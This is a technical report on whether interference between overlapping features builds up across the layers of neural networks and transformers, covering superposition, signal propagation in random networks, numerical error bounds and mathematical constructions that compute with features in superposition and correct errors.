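# Does feature interference build up with depth in neural networks, and what follows for claims of linear representation?

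## Overlapping features and the question of depth

A neural network stores what it has computed about an input as lists of numbers. Researchers often describe such a list as a sum of directions, each standing for a *feature* of the input, such as "this text is French". Large networks appear to represent more features than a list has numbers. The directions must then overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called *interference*. Interference can be small at any one layer, but a modern language model has dozens of layers, each working from the output of the one before, so small errors can die out, accumulate slowly or grow rapidly. Which of these happens matters for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, because many of its methods assume that simple linear readouts work at every depth.

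### The parts of a transformer

A network processes its input in *layers*. A layer's outputs, called its *activations*, form a vector with D entries, or dimensions. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the result is a *neuron*.

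Most language models are *transformers*, which have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) is a small plain network that works on each token separately. Neither overwrites the residual stream h. Each computes a vector and adds it:

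h_new = h + F(N(h))

Here F is the sublayer and N is *normalization*, which rescales the vector to a standard size before the sublayer uses it. RMSNorm, the common form, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; LayerNorm first subtracts their mean. A model with 48 layers makes 96 such additions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction written by one sublayer stays in the sum until a later sublayer cancels it.

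The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give essentially the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, usually with a *linear probe*. They collect activations h for inputs with a known property and fit a vector v so that v·h predicts the property. The probe plays no part in the network's computation.

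### Superposition and interference

The present form of the idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their account an activation vector is a weighted sum,

h = Σ f_i w_i

where f_i is the value of feature i on this input and w_i is its *feature direction*. *Superposition* means that there are more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rarity makes the bargain worthwhile, because features that are seldom active seldom disturb each other.

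The disturbance follows directly from the sum. Reading feature i with a vector v_i gives

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) f_j

The first term is the feature's own contribution, and the second is the interference.

To estimate the interference, suppose each feature has a random unit vector in D dimensions as its direction and is read along that direction. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to one, so by symmetry each averages 1/D, and the overlap of two random unit vectors has a typical size of 1/√D. If k other features are active, each with value 1, their overlaps with the feature being read have random signs, so the variances add to k/D and the interference has a typical size of √(k/D). With D = 4,096 and k = 40, a single overlap is about 0.016 and the total interference is about 0.1. The feature's own contribution is 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about ten.

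Training can hardly reduce the average squared overlap between features below what random directions give. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound that gives the minimum for this average over any arrangement of unit vectors. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is within half a percent of the random value, 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions. But training can change which features overlap. Two features that never occur together can share a direction with little interference, and two that usually occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can even reinforce each other. Training can also make a feature's readout vector differ from its direction, so that the readout avoids the features that would interfere most.

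The figure of 0.1 describes a typical input. If all forty overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to about 0.63, enough to make an absent feature look present. This gap between the typical and worst case explains why two results seem to disagree. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, required one linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, and proved that the width must then grow almost as k². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required only that the readout work with high probability for any given set of active features, and found that a width proportional to k is enough. Both widths also grow with the logarithm of the total number of features. Ignoring the logarithms, holding interference to 0.1 with forty active features takes about 4,000 dimensions by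 the lenient standard and about 160,000 by the strict one. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so if they keep interference low, they probably do so on typical inputs, with no guarantee for rare combinations.

All of this assumes that large models use superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, call the evidence for this indirect. It is mainly that *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) find directions that people can interpret. An SAE is a model that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

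### Two strengths of linear representation

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions and that a linear map can read them. Garg and colleagues separate these two parts, because activations can be a sum of feature directions even when no linear map can recover the features' values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds to the hypothesis the condition that at most a small number K of features are active on any one input. Without some such limit, no one could recover the individual features from their sum.

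In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) define two standards for how well a linear readout must recover a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0). A feature has a *weak* linear representation if some hyperplane (the higher-dimensional version of a straight line across a page) separates all inputs with the feature from all inputs without it. It has an *ε-linear* representation if some linear readout comes within ε of the feature's true value on every input. When ε is below one half, the second standard guarantees a gap between the two groups of inputs, whereas the weak standard lets them come arbitrarily close.

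A later layer needs the gap to compute with the feature. For example, to detect texts that are French and about cooking, the layer can add the two readouts, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. If both readouts are within ε of the truth, the result is within 2ε of 1 when both features are present and within 2ε of 0 otherwise. Under the weak standard, two texts on opposite sides of a boundary can have almost identical activations. A layer with fixed weights can stretch differences only by a limited factor, so its outputs for the two texts are also almost identical, and very little interference can swap them.

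Hänni and colleagues make a stronger claim, that for some weakly represented features no MLP layer of any width can make the combination separable. Their example is a square of inputs (x₁, x₂) in which one feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0. The example does not support the claim, because the smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both features are present, and three ReLU neurons can compute it. The example does show that no layer can separate inputs with both features from the rest by a fixed margin, which in a network with interference is nearly as bad as not separating them.

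The French-cooking layer also shows how error can build up with depth. Its inputs were accurate to within ε, but its output is accurate only to within 2ε, and the next layer takes that output as its input. Ten such layers would multiply the worst-case error by about a thousand. Hänni and colleagues therefore place error-correcting layers between the computing layers in their deep constructions.

### Four kinds of error

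Experiments on depth measure several different quantities called "noise" or "error", so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

An *outside perturbation* is a change that a researcher makes deliberately. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the residual stream at an early layer of six language models toward a chosen direction, then measured how far the activations near the end of each model moved. Such an experiment measures how later layers respond to a disturbance.

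*Fresh interference* is the interference a layer itself adds when it writes new features along overlapping directions. A perturbation experiment can detect very little of it, because the disturbed and undisturbed runs both contain it and comparing them largely cancels it out.

*Readout error* is the difference between what a probe returns at some layer and the true value of the feature. Interference contributes to it, as do badly fitted probes and features stored in a form that no linear map can read well. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example with two features in a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, where each is present independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A readout that applies ReLU to h and to −h explains about 99 percent when p is 1 percent. A low probe score in a deep layer therefore does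 not necessarily mean that interference has destroyed the information. Linear readability can also improve with depth, as early probing work on vision models found.

The *error of an interpretability tool* comes from the tool rather than the network. Vompa replaced the activations at layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from several sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had the same dictionary size and the same limit of 32 active directions, but selected those directions differently. A standard design raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10 from a base of 1.98, while one that picked its directions one after another raised it by 0.04. The model was the same both times, so at least 0.06 of the standard design's increase cannot be interference inside the network.

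### Counting errors across layers

A simple model connects the first two of these quantities to the third. Measure the error in a feature's readout in units of the feature's own contribution, and call its variance at layer ℓ σ²_ℓ. The next layer multiplies the error it receives by a factor g, the *per-layer gain*, and adds fresh interference of typical size η. If the new error is independent of the old one, their variances add:

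σ²_{ℓ+1} = g² σ²_ℓ + η²

Starting from a clean input, the variance after L layers is η²(1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^{2(L−1)}). For g below 1 the sum levels off at η²/(1 − g²). At g = 1 the error grows as the square root of depth, and above 1 it grows exponentially. For a network of 48 layers the difference is large:

| Gain g | Error after 48 layers | The same, if η = 0.01 | Factor applied to a perturbation over 48 layers |
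|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 2.3η | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 | about 6.9η | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 210η | 2.1 | 97 |

If each layer adds one percent interference (η = 0.01), the feature is still perfectly readable at the end when the gain g is 0.9 or 1, but a gain of 1.1 produces an error twice the size of the feature. The boundary is close to 1. At g = 1.06, the error reaches about 47η, nearly half the distance between "absent" and "present". Experimenters therefore need to measure the gain to within a few percent before they can conclude much about a deep network.

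Interference should be measured relative to the length of the activations, because activations can grow from layer to layer and an error that grows at the same rate does no harm. Normalization alone cannot reduce this relative interference because, as Vompa points out, RMSNorm scales signal and interference by the same factor.

*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) injected noise into one hidden layer at a time in very small networks, with 20 neurons per hidden layer, and found that accuracy fell further when the noise entered earlier. A gain above 1, the unfavourable case, would produce that pattern. Networks this small are weak evidence about transformers, which also have a residual stream to carry features forward.

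The model makes two assumptions that may not hold in real networks. The first is that the errors introduced at different layers are independent. If the same features overlap in the same way at every layer, these errors share a sign and add directly, so a gain of 1 gives 48η instead of 6.9η. The second is that a single number g describes a layer. A layer could damp small errors and pass on large ones. It could also damp errors in most directions but preserve anything along a feature direction. Error correction would have to work this way, since it must remove interference and keep the features. In such a network, the gain measured along random directions could be well below 1 while an error along a real feature direction passed through every layer undiminished.

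## How perturbations grow or shrink in randomly initialised networks

Whether errors build up depends on the per-layer gain, which researchers can calculate for a wide network with random weights but must measure in a trained one. Networks start training with random weights, so the calculation describes their starting point. It also isolates the effect of the architecture, because random weights contain nothing learned.

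### Two inputs passing through random layers

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied plain networks before any training. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/D, where D is the number of neurons in a layer, and each added constant (bias) from one with variance σ_b². The input to a neuron is then a sum of many small independent terms, so the inputs across a wide layer follow a normal distribution with mean zero. A single number describes that distribution, the mean square q. From one layer to the next it changes as

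q_{ℓ+1} = σ_w² E[φ(√q_ℓ z)²] + σ_b²

where φ is the nonlinear function, z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z. The formula replaces an average over the actual neurons with an expected value. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation, and it is exact for infinitely wide layers. With φ = tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, q usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers, whatever the size of the input.

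Next, send two inputs through the same network, and let c be the correlation between the values they produce in a layer. Once both have reached q*,

c_{ℓ+1} = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_ℓ. Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always remains 1. The fate of a small perturbation depends on what happens just below 1.

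To see this directly, compare an input with a slightly perturbed copy, and call the difference at neuron j δ_j. The nonlinear function turns it into φ'(h_j)δ_j, where φ' is the slope of φ and h_j is the neuron's input. The next layer's random weights mix these differences. Because the weights are independent, the cross terms average to zero and only the squares remain. For a generic perturbation, the layer therefore multiplies the mean squared difference by

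χ = σ_w² E[φ'(√q* z)²]

This is also the slope of the correlation formula at c = 1. The unsquared difference changes by a factor of √χ.

### Order, chaos and the line between them

When χ is below 1, any two inputs end up with the same activations. Poole and colleagues call this the *ordered phase*. When χ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, and even very similar inputs separate until their correlation settles below 1. The line χ = 1 in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b² is called the *critical line* or the edge of chaos.

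Over 50 layers, the squared difference shrinks to about 0.5 percent of its initial value if χ = 0.9 and grows about 117-fold if χ = 1.1. The depth scale, 1/|ln χ|, is the number of layers over which the squared difference changes by a factor of e (about 2.7). It is about ten layers in both examples and infinite at χ = 1.

ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and half the inputs are positive, so χ = σ_w²/2. Setting σ_w² = 2, known as He initialization, gives χ = 1. With no biases, it also keeps q constant, because ReLU halves the mean square. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) point out in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* that this choice puts only ReLU networks on the critical line.

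In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used the depth scale to predict how deep a network can be and still train. They tried to train plain networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify small images, varying σ_w². Training worked when the depth was less than about six times the depth scale for correlations. In the ordered phase that scale is 1/|ln χ|, so χ = 0.9 allows about 57 layers. The mean squared gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer going back from the output, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

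In the ordered phase, features die out along with interference errors. A random layer multiplies the square of every small difference by the same χ, whether the difference is between a clean activation and a perturbed one or between a French text and an English one. An error from an earlier layer therefore has a gain of 1 relative to the feature's own contribution, whatever the value of χ.

New errors at each layer make it harder to preserve a feature in the ordered phase. The feature shrinks from the first layer onward, while an error that enters at layer 40 has had little time to shrink. Suppose a feature starts with size 1 and each layer adds an independent error of size η. If we treat all differences as small, the error after 50 layers, relative to the feature's size at that layer, is about 44η for χ = 0.9, 7η for χ = 1 and 3η for χ = 1.1. The relative error is smallest in the chaotic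 phase only because this calculation ignores saturation.

Saturation works against features, because they are large differences. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the next term for smooth functions such as tanh. Writing ε for 1 − c, which is proportional to the squared difference,

ε_{ℓ+1} = χ ε_ℓ − κ ε_ℓ²

with κ positive. The layer thus multiplies a large difference by less than a small one. On the critical line with κ = 0.1, a difference of ε = 0.5 falls to 0.14 over 50 layers, while one of 0.005 hardly changes. A feature that began a hundred times larger than an error, in squared terms, ends about 29 times larger. Error correction would have to widen that gap instead.

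Schoenholz and colleagues also studied noise that enters at every layer, using *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. Two copies of one input drift apart when different neurons are switched off in each, so their correlation no longer stays at 1 and no choice of weights gives an infinite depth scale. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off just 1 percent of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout noise is the theory's closest counterpart to fresh interference, but it changes on every pass. The interference on a given input is always the same, so training could adapt the weights to it.

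Because real layers have finite width, the growth factor varies randomly from layer to layer. Caesar explains why the average over many networks can mislead. If each layer multiplied the squared difference by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average squared difference would stay constant because a few networks would have unusually many factors of 1.1. In most networks, however, it would fall by 1 percent every two layers. In tanh networks with 64 neurons per layer, on the critical line for infinite width, the median squared gradient falls to 8 percent of its starting value over 96 layers. The effect depends on depth divided by width. With 4,096 neurons per layer and the same depth, the same formula gives 96 percent, so the infinite-width theory is a good approximation for layers as wide as those of language models.

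### Residual connections and normalization

In a residual network, each sublayer adds its output to the stream, so a small difference δ becomes δ + Jδ, where J is the sublayer's linear response. With random weights, Jδ is as likely to point along δ as against it, so the cross term in the squared length of δ + Jδ averages to zero. The squared length of the difference therefore grows on average by a factor of 1 + χ_F, where χ_F is the factor by which the sublayer alone would multiply it. A random residual network therefore does not shrink a generic perturbation on average.

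Without normalization, the squared difference grows exponentially with depth. With χ_F = 0.2, 48 MLP sublayers multiply it by about 6,300. For ReLU sublayers without biases, however, the mean square of the stream grows by the same factor, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the stream.

Most current language models normalize the stream before each sublayer, which turns the exponential into a power of depth. The sublayer's input now always has the same size, so each layer adds about the same amount, a, to the mean square of the stream:

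q_ℓ ≈ q_0 + aℓ

Normalization divides the perturbation by √q_ℓ, so the sublayers' squared response to it is b/q_ℓ times the squared perturbation, for some constant b. In deep layers q_ℓ ≈ aℓ, which makes this factor roughly b/(aℓ). Each layer therefore multiplies the squared perturbation by about 1 + ζ/ℓ, where ζ = b/a. The logarithm of the product of these factors over the first ℓ layers is about ζ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/ℓ), which grows like ζ ln ℓ, so the squared perturbation grows as ℓ^ζ.

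Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, worked out the exponent for transformers with random weights:

ζ = m / (m + v)

Here m and v are the mean squares that the MLP and attention, respectively, add at each layer. The MLP adds to both the perturbation and the stream. Attention adds to the stream but hardly passes on a perturbation that differs from token to token, because with random weights it averages over many tokens. The exponent is therefore at most 1, and the perturbation grows no faster than the stream.

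For the default weight scales of the vision transformer in Alekseev's experiments, ζ is 2/3. In deep layers, each doubling of depth then multiplies the squared perturbation by about 1.6 and the mean square of the stream by 2, so the perturbation's squared size relative to the stream falls by a fifth. Alekseev's equations give the differences between the tokens of a text the same exponent, so their relative squared size also falls by a fifth, and signal and error shrink together as in the ordered phase. Attention does not average out a perturbation common to all tokens, and by the same equations that perturbation grows at the same rate as the stream.

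The power law depends on a full-strength residual connection. Doshi and colleagues let the connection multiply the old stream by a number μ before adding the new output. For networks without attention they found a depth scale of

1 / |ln(μ² + (1 − μ²)r)|

where r compares a layer's squared response to a difference with the mean square it adds. For r = 0.5, the depth scale is 1.4 layers with no residual connection and 10 layers with μ = 0.9. At μ = 1 it is infinite, whatever the weight variances.

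Some recent transformers drop normalization and instead apply an S-shaped function, such as tanh(αh), to each entry of the stream. Alekseev showed that perturbations then grow faster than any power of the depth ℓ. The stream's mean square still grows in proportion to ℓ, since the function's outputs level off at ±1. The function passes on perturbations only in entries near zero, where it is steep, and the share of such entries falls as 1/√ℓ as the stream grows. The growth factor at layer ℓ is therefore about 1 + 1/(2√(λℓ)), where λ depends on the weight scales and on α. The product of these factors over layers grows as exp(√(ℓ/λ)), a *stretched exponential*.

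| Architecture, with random weights | Mean square of the activations | Squared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, after q settles | constant | χ^ℓ |
| Residual ReLU network without normalization | (1 + χ_F)^ℓ | (1 + χ_F)^ℓ |
| Transformer with normalization before each sublayer | proportional to ℓ | ℓ^ζ, with ζ at most 1 |
| Transformer with an S-shaped function instead | proportional to ℓ | exp(√(ℓ/λ)) |

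The last two rows are not far apart at the depths of present models. With the default weight scales and α = 1, the formulas give growth in the squared perturbation between layers 12 and 48 of about 2.5 times with normalization and a little over 5 times without it, while the mean square of the stream grows fourfold in both cases. On real images, Alekseev's predictions for the middle and later parts of a 128-layer vision transformer were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. In training tests, the models without normalization failed beyond a certain depth, which was shallower for larger α, while those with normalization trained about equally fast at every depth tried.

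### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Attention can also fail in ways that a plain network cannot. For each token, attention computes a score for every token in the text, exponentiates the scores and scales them into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses this step at random initialisation by treating the scores as random energies in a model from statistical physics. The paper writes the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens in the text.

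For long texts, attention changes sharply at a critical value of β, which is √2 when the tokens are normalized and unrelated. Below this value, many tokens contribute comparably to the average, so every token receives nearly the same output. Over many layers, this makes all tokens alike, a failure called *rank collapse*. Above the critical value, a few large scores dominate, so each token attends to only a handful of others, determined by the random weights, and training becomes unstable. This is called *entropy collapse* because the attention weights have low entropy. With 1,024 tokens, the change occurs when the scores have a standard deviation of about 3.7, though it is gradual in texts of finite length.

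Residual connections counteract rank collapse by carrying each token's own vector forward, but they do not prevent entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend small score weights and strong residual connections. They trained a 60-layer version of the language model BERT from two starting points in each regime. The models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train, as the theory predicted. They also calculated that rank collapse sets in much later when normalization comes before the sublayers rather than after them.

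Below the critical value, the averaging can improve the signal-to-noise ratio of some features, unlike the other mechanisms in these random networks. If interference varies independently among T tokens, averaging shrinks it by a factor of √T, while a feature that all the tokens share, such as the language of the text, is unchanged. A feature of a single token shrinks by a factor of T, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls.

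### Typical errors and worst cases

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so nearly every operation adds a small rounding error. These errors enter at every layer, so they resemble interference more closely than a single outside perturbation does. They also show how much a guaranteed bound can differ from typical behaviour.

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) gives a simple bound. If a sublayer stretches any difference by a factor of at most ρ, then adding its output to the stream multiplies an error by at most 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and 96 sublayers, the bound allows an error to grow about 9,400-fold. In the random-weight theory, where the squares add, the same sublayers would multiply it by at most about 1.6. The two figures differ only because the bound covers the case where every sublayer responds in exactly the direction of the existing error, while random responses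 are nearly perpendicular to it.

In *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on the rounding error of a complete transformer. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. When all layers are identical, the factor per layer is one plus 4√D times two quantities that depend on the attention weights, where D is the dimension of the stream. Even if both quantities were 1, a stream of 4,096 dimensions would give a factor of 257 per layer, or more than 10^115 after 48 layers. If rounding errors came anywhere near this bound, the model would be unusable on any computer.

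To check this numerically, Budzinskiy and colleagues generated 5,000 random transformers, each with 40 identical layers and a width of 20, and simulated rounding to between 10 and 15 digits. The mean relative error did grow almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower because, as in Caesar's example, rare cases dominated the mean.

The set-up favoured such cases because its identical layers stretch the same directions repeatedly and its attention weights were very large. These weights give attention scores with a standard deviation of at least 20, whereas Giorlandino and Goldt's formula puts the critical value for 20 tokens at about 2.4. When the largest score decides the output and two scores are nearly tied, a tiny error can change the output greatly, which may explain the rare large errors. In a more ordinary setting, *TTrace* (2025), a study of error checking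 in distributed training, estimated that rounding errors in a GPT model running in 16-bit arithmetic were about the size of the machine precision.

### From random weights to interference

The random-weight theory is good evidence that depth alone does not make errors explode. With normalization and full-strength residual connections, a generic perturbation at first grows no faster than the residual stream. Extending this result to interference in a trained model requires assuming that trained layers respond to interference as random layers respond to a generic perturbation, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

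One reason is that a trained layer's response can align with the error it receives. Random weights are independent of that error, so their response is almost perpendicular to it and the squared lengths add. Interference consists of other features' directions, and training shapes the weights to respond to those directions. If a layer's response to a feature lies partly along the feature's own direction, the interference grows in proportion to the response rather than to its square, as in the 9,400-fold example. If the response opposes that direction, the interference shrinks, which random weights cannot achieve on average. Training can therefore raise or lower the gain enough to matter over dozens of layers.

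Trained models also differ from random ones. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, passed 96 long documents through 8 trained language models and, in 156 untrained runs, through models whose weights inside the layers they had replaced with random ones. At each layer they measured how far a document's tokens lay, on average, from those of other documents, and how many directions the tokens within the document varied over. Most untrained runs moved toward one of two extremes with depth. With small weights, the tokens of a document became nearly identical, and with large weights, the documents became hard to tell apart. All the trained models moved into the same intermediate region, typically about a tenth of the way through the network, and stayed there.

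Song and colleagues estimated that the layers of trained models pull both measures back toward a central point, while the layers of untrained models push them away from it along one direction. The drift toward collapse or noise in random networks is therefore a poor predictor of what happens in trained ones. This doesn't establish that trained models correct interference, because errors can accumulate in individual features while the overall spread of a document's tokens stays the same.

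In the trained language model that *Chaos in reason* (2026) examined, a perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Neither a constant χ nor a single power law describes this pattern. The perturbation's size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size, so that test showed no sign that layers damp small errors more strongly than large ones.

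A random network cannot reduce interference without also reducing the features, except by averaging over tokens, because its weights are independent of the feature directions. Error correction requires weights that depend on those directions.

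## Mathematical constructions that compute with overlapping features over many layers

Weights that depend on the feature directions can treat features and interference differently. Researchers have used this to construct networks mathematically and prove bounds on their errors. These networks perform *computation in superposition*, meaning that a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, and both its inputs and its outputs lie along overlapping directions. Such a construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

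### Computing every pair with few neurons

Hänni and colleagues begin with a task they call the *universal AND*. The input is a list of m features, each present (1) or absent (0), with at most k present at once. For every pair of features, the layer must compute whether both are present. The obvious method, used in the French-cooking example, is to give each pair its own neuron, which takes 499,500 neurons for a thousand features.

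Far fewer neurons are enough if each one helps detect many pairs. If the m inputs arrive as separate numbers, not yet in superposition, each of the D neurons can add up a random subset of them, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. It is then active only when at least two features in its subset are present. The network can test whether features A and B are both present by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. Each of these neurons outputs at least 1 if both features are present. If only A is present, a neuron's output is positive only when its subset contains another present feature.

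For example, if there are 10,000 neurons and each neuron's subset includes each feature with a probability of 5 percent, a given pair of features shares about 25 neurons. If A is present along with two features other than B, each of those two appears in about 5 percent of the shared neurons, so the average over the shared neurons is about 0.1 instead of 0. If A, B and one other feature are present, the average is about 1.05 instead of 1. With 10,000 input features, the same 10,000 neurons are used for about 50 million pairs. Some pairs share fewer neurons than average and have larger errors.

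In general, a subset must include each feature with a probability of at least about 1/√D, or some pairs would share no neuron. The error is then about k/√D. For a fixed k, keeping the error below ε therefore requires a width proportional to 1/ε², multiplied by powers of log m to allow for chance variation between pairs.

Inputs in superposition make the task harder, because each neuron adds up readouts that contain interference. For a small fixed k, each readout is off by about 1/√D, and a neuron adds about m/√D of them. If the errors have random signs, their sum is about √m/D^(3/4), which is small only when D is well above m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues give m^(2/3) as the width in their abstract, but their theorem gives a smaller width, √m/ε², again ignoring logarithms.

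The theorem requires only that some arrangement of feature directions works, and a convenient arrangement can avoid the noise altogether. If each feature's direction has a 1 for every neuron that should read it and a 0 elsewhere, each entry of the input vector is already the sum of one subset. Only the first layer can rely on this. Later layers must read features that earlier layers computed with errors, so m^(2/3) is more relevant for a deep network.

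Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights. For any features A and B, the neurons fall into two groups, those whose random weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the inputs to the first group are larger, whether positive or negative, and ReLU turns this wider spread into a higher average output. On average, the two groups differ only when both features are present, so a linear readout can detect the combination by comparing them. A probe could therefore find "French and about cooking" in a layer that never learned that combination. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful probe may be weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

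### Removing errors by rounding

Hänni and colleagues stop errors from multiplying across stacked AND layers by placing correcting layers between the computing ones. A single wide layer would also avoid the problem, since a circuit with L layers of two-input gates is equivalent to a sum of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs each, and one layer can compute all of these. They use many layers instead because the width of that single layer would grow exponentially with L.

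The correcting layer takes in m features with small readout errors and returns the same features along new directions. It assigns each feature to a random set of neurons and gives each connection a random sign. Each neuron is in the set with probability 1/√(kD), so each feature has about √(D/k) neurons. The layer reads each feature from its old direction and adds the result, multiplied by the connection's sign, to each of the feature's neurons.

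If the readouts were perfect, every neuron would receive a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1. Errors shift the number slightly, so the layer rounds it to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. Two ReLUs make one step of the rounding function:

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This expression is 0 for x up to 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3 and stays at 1 after that. Four such steps form a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it erases any error smaller than 1/3.

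The rounding works only if the errors reaching each neuron add up to less than 1/3. A neuron is connected to about m/√(kD) features and receives the readout errors of all of them, including those of absent features. If each readout is off by ε, the random signs give a total of about

ε √(m/√(kD))

For a fixed k, overlapping directions make ε at least about 1/√D. The total then stays small only if m is below about D^1.5, which gives the exponent in the final theorem.

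The number of features present at once is also limited. The staircase stops at 2, so three present features on one neuron can produce a wrong value. The expected number of such neurons is about √(k³/D), which is below one when k is less than D^(1/3). For a width of 4,096, this allows 16 present features, fewer than the forty in the example at the start of the report. The features must also be either present or absent, because rounding would destroy a feature that comes in degrees, such as how favourable a review is.

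Some error remains after the rounding because the new directions also overlap. Together, the k present features share about one neuron with any other feature. A readout averages over √(D/k) neurons, so its error is about √(k/D), whatever the error was before the correction. The per-layer gain g may be very large for errors above the limit, but it is zero for errors below it, so those errors do not accumulate.

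A layer tolerates less incoming error as the number of features grows. Ignoring constants, logarithms and k, a layer with D = 10,000 outputs an error of about 0.01. With 10,000 features, it tolerates incoming errors of up to 0.1. With a million features (D^1.5), it tolerates only about 0.01, the same size as its output error. At that capacity, the lemma of Hänni and colleagues guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor that is a power of log D.

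Alternating the two kinds of layer gives the main theorem. A network with 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can emulate a circuit with L layers of m gates each. The circuit can include two-input gates other than AND, because the network can build them from ANDs. For instance, "exactly one of x and y" is x + y − 2(x AND y). The circuit must keep at most k values true at every layer, which rules out a gate that is true when a rare feature is absent. The probability that a layer fails shrinks faster than any power of m, so the total probability of failure is negligible even if the number of layers is a fixed power of m, however large that power.

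This result is about extremely wide networks. With D = 4,096 and four present features, random directions give readout errors of about 0.03. If the network has 4,096 features, the same as the number of dimensions, each neuron in the correcting layer is connected to 32 features and receives noise of about 0.18, so about 6 percent of the neurons would round to the wrong number. By the same formula, a network would need a width of about eight million to hold ten times as many features as dimensions with the noise at a quarter of the 1/3 tolerance. Any correction in a real language model must need less width than this design. It might still be detectable, because flat steps make later layers insensitive to small changes. Researchers have looked for such insensitivity by perturbing the activations of language models.

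### Running many small circuits in one network

A different design does not correct noise in the features that are present, but keeps it out of those that are absent. Suppose one large network with D neurons per layer must run T small networks, or *circuits*, each with d neurons per layer. D is less than Td, so the circuits cannot each have their own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the neurons of an inactive circuit should all output zero.

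Each circuit neuron has copies on S neurons of the large network, and a readout averages the S copies. The large layer consists of d blocks with D/d neurons each. Copies of every circuit's first neuron go into the first block, copies of its second neuron into the second block, and so on, so two neurons of the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network. Two different circuits share at most one neuron in each block.

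The *overlap error* comes from these shared neurons. In a given block, two circuits share a neuron with a probability of about S²d/D. When they do, one of the S copies picks up the other circuit's value, which shifts the average by 1/S of that value. The mean squared shift is therefore (S²d/D)(1/S²) = d/D. With z active circuits, the overlap error in an inactive circuit is about

√(zd/D)

The *propagation error* arises because the weights of inactive circuits are still part of the large network. The next layer applies those weights to the small errors that the inactive circuits have picked up, and some of the results leak back into the active circuits through shared neurons. Each inactive circuit contributes about √(d/D) times its own error. If the contributions are independent, the T circuits together contribute √(Td/D) times that error, and the total is

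√(Td/D) × √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

This error is usually the largest, but it first appears in the second layer, because the designer can store the inputs so that every value in an inactive circuit starts at exactly zero and has no error to pass on. A test network with only one computing layer therefore doesn't show this error.

Interference can also switch a neuron on or off when it should not, causing a *ReLU error*. This adds nothing to the estimate because ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. The output therefore changes by no more than the interference already included in the other two terms.

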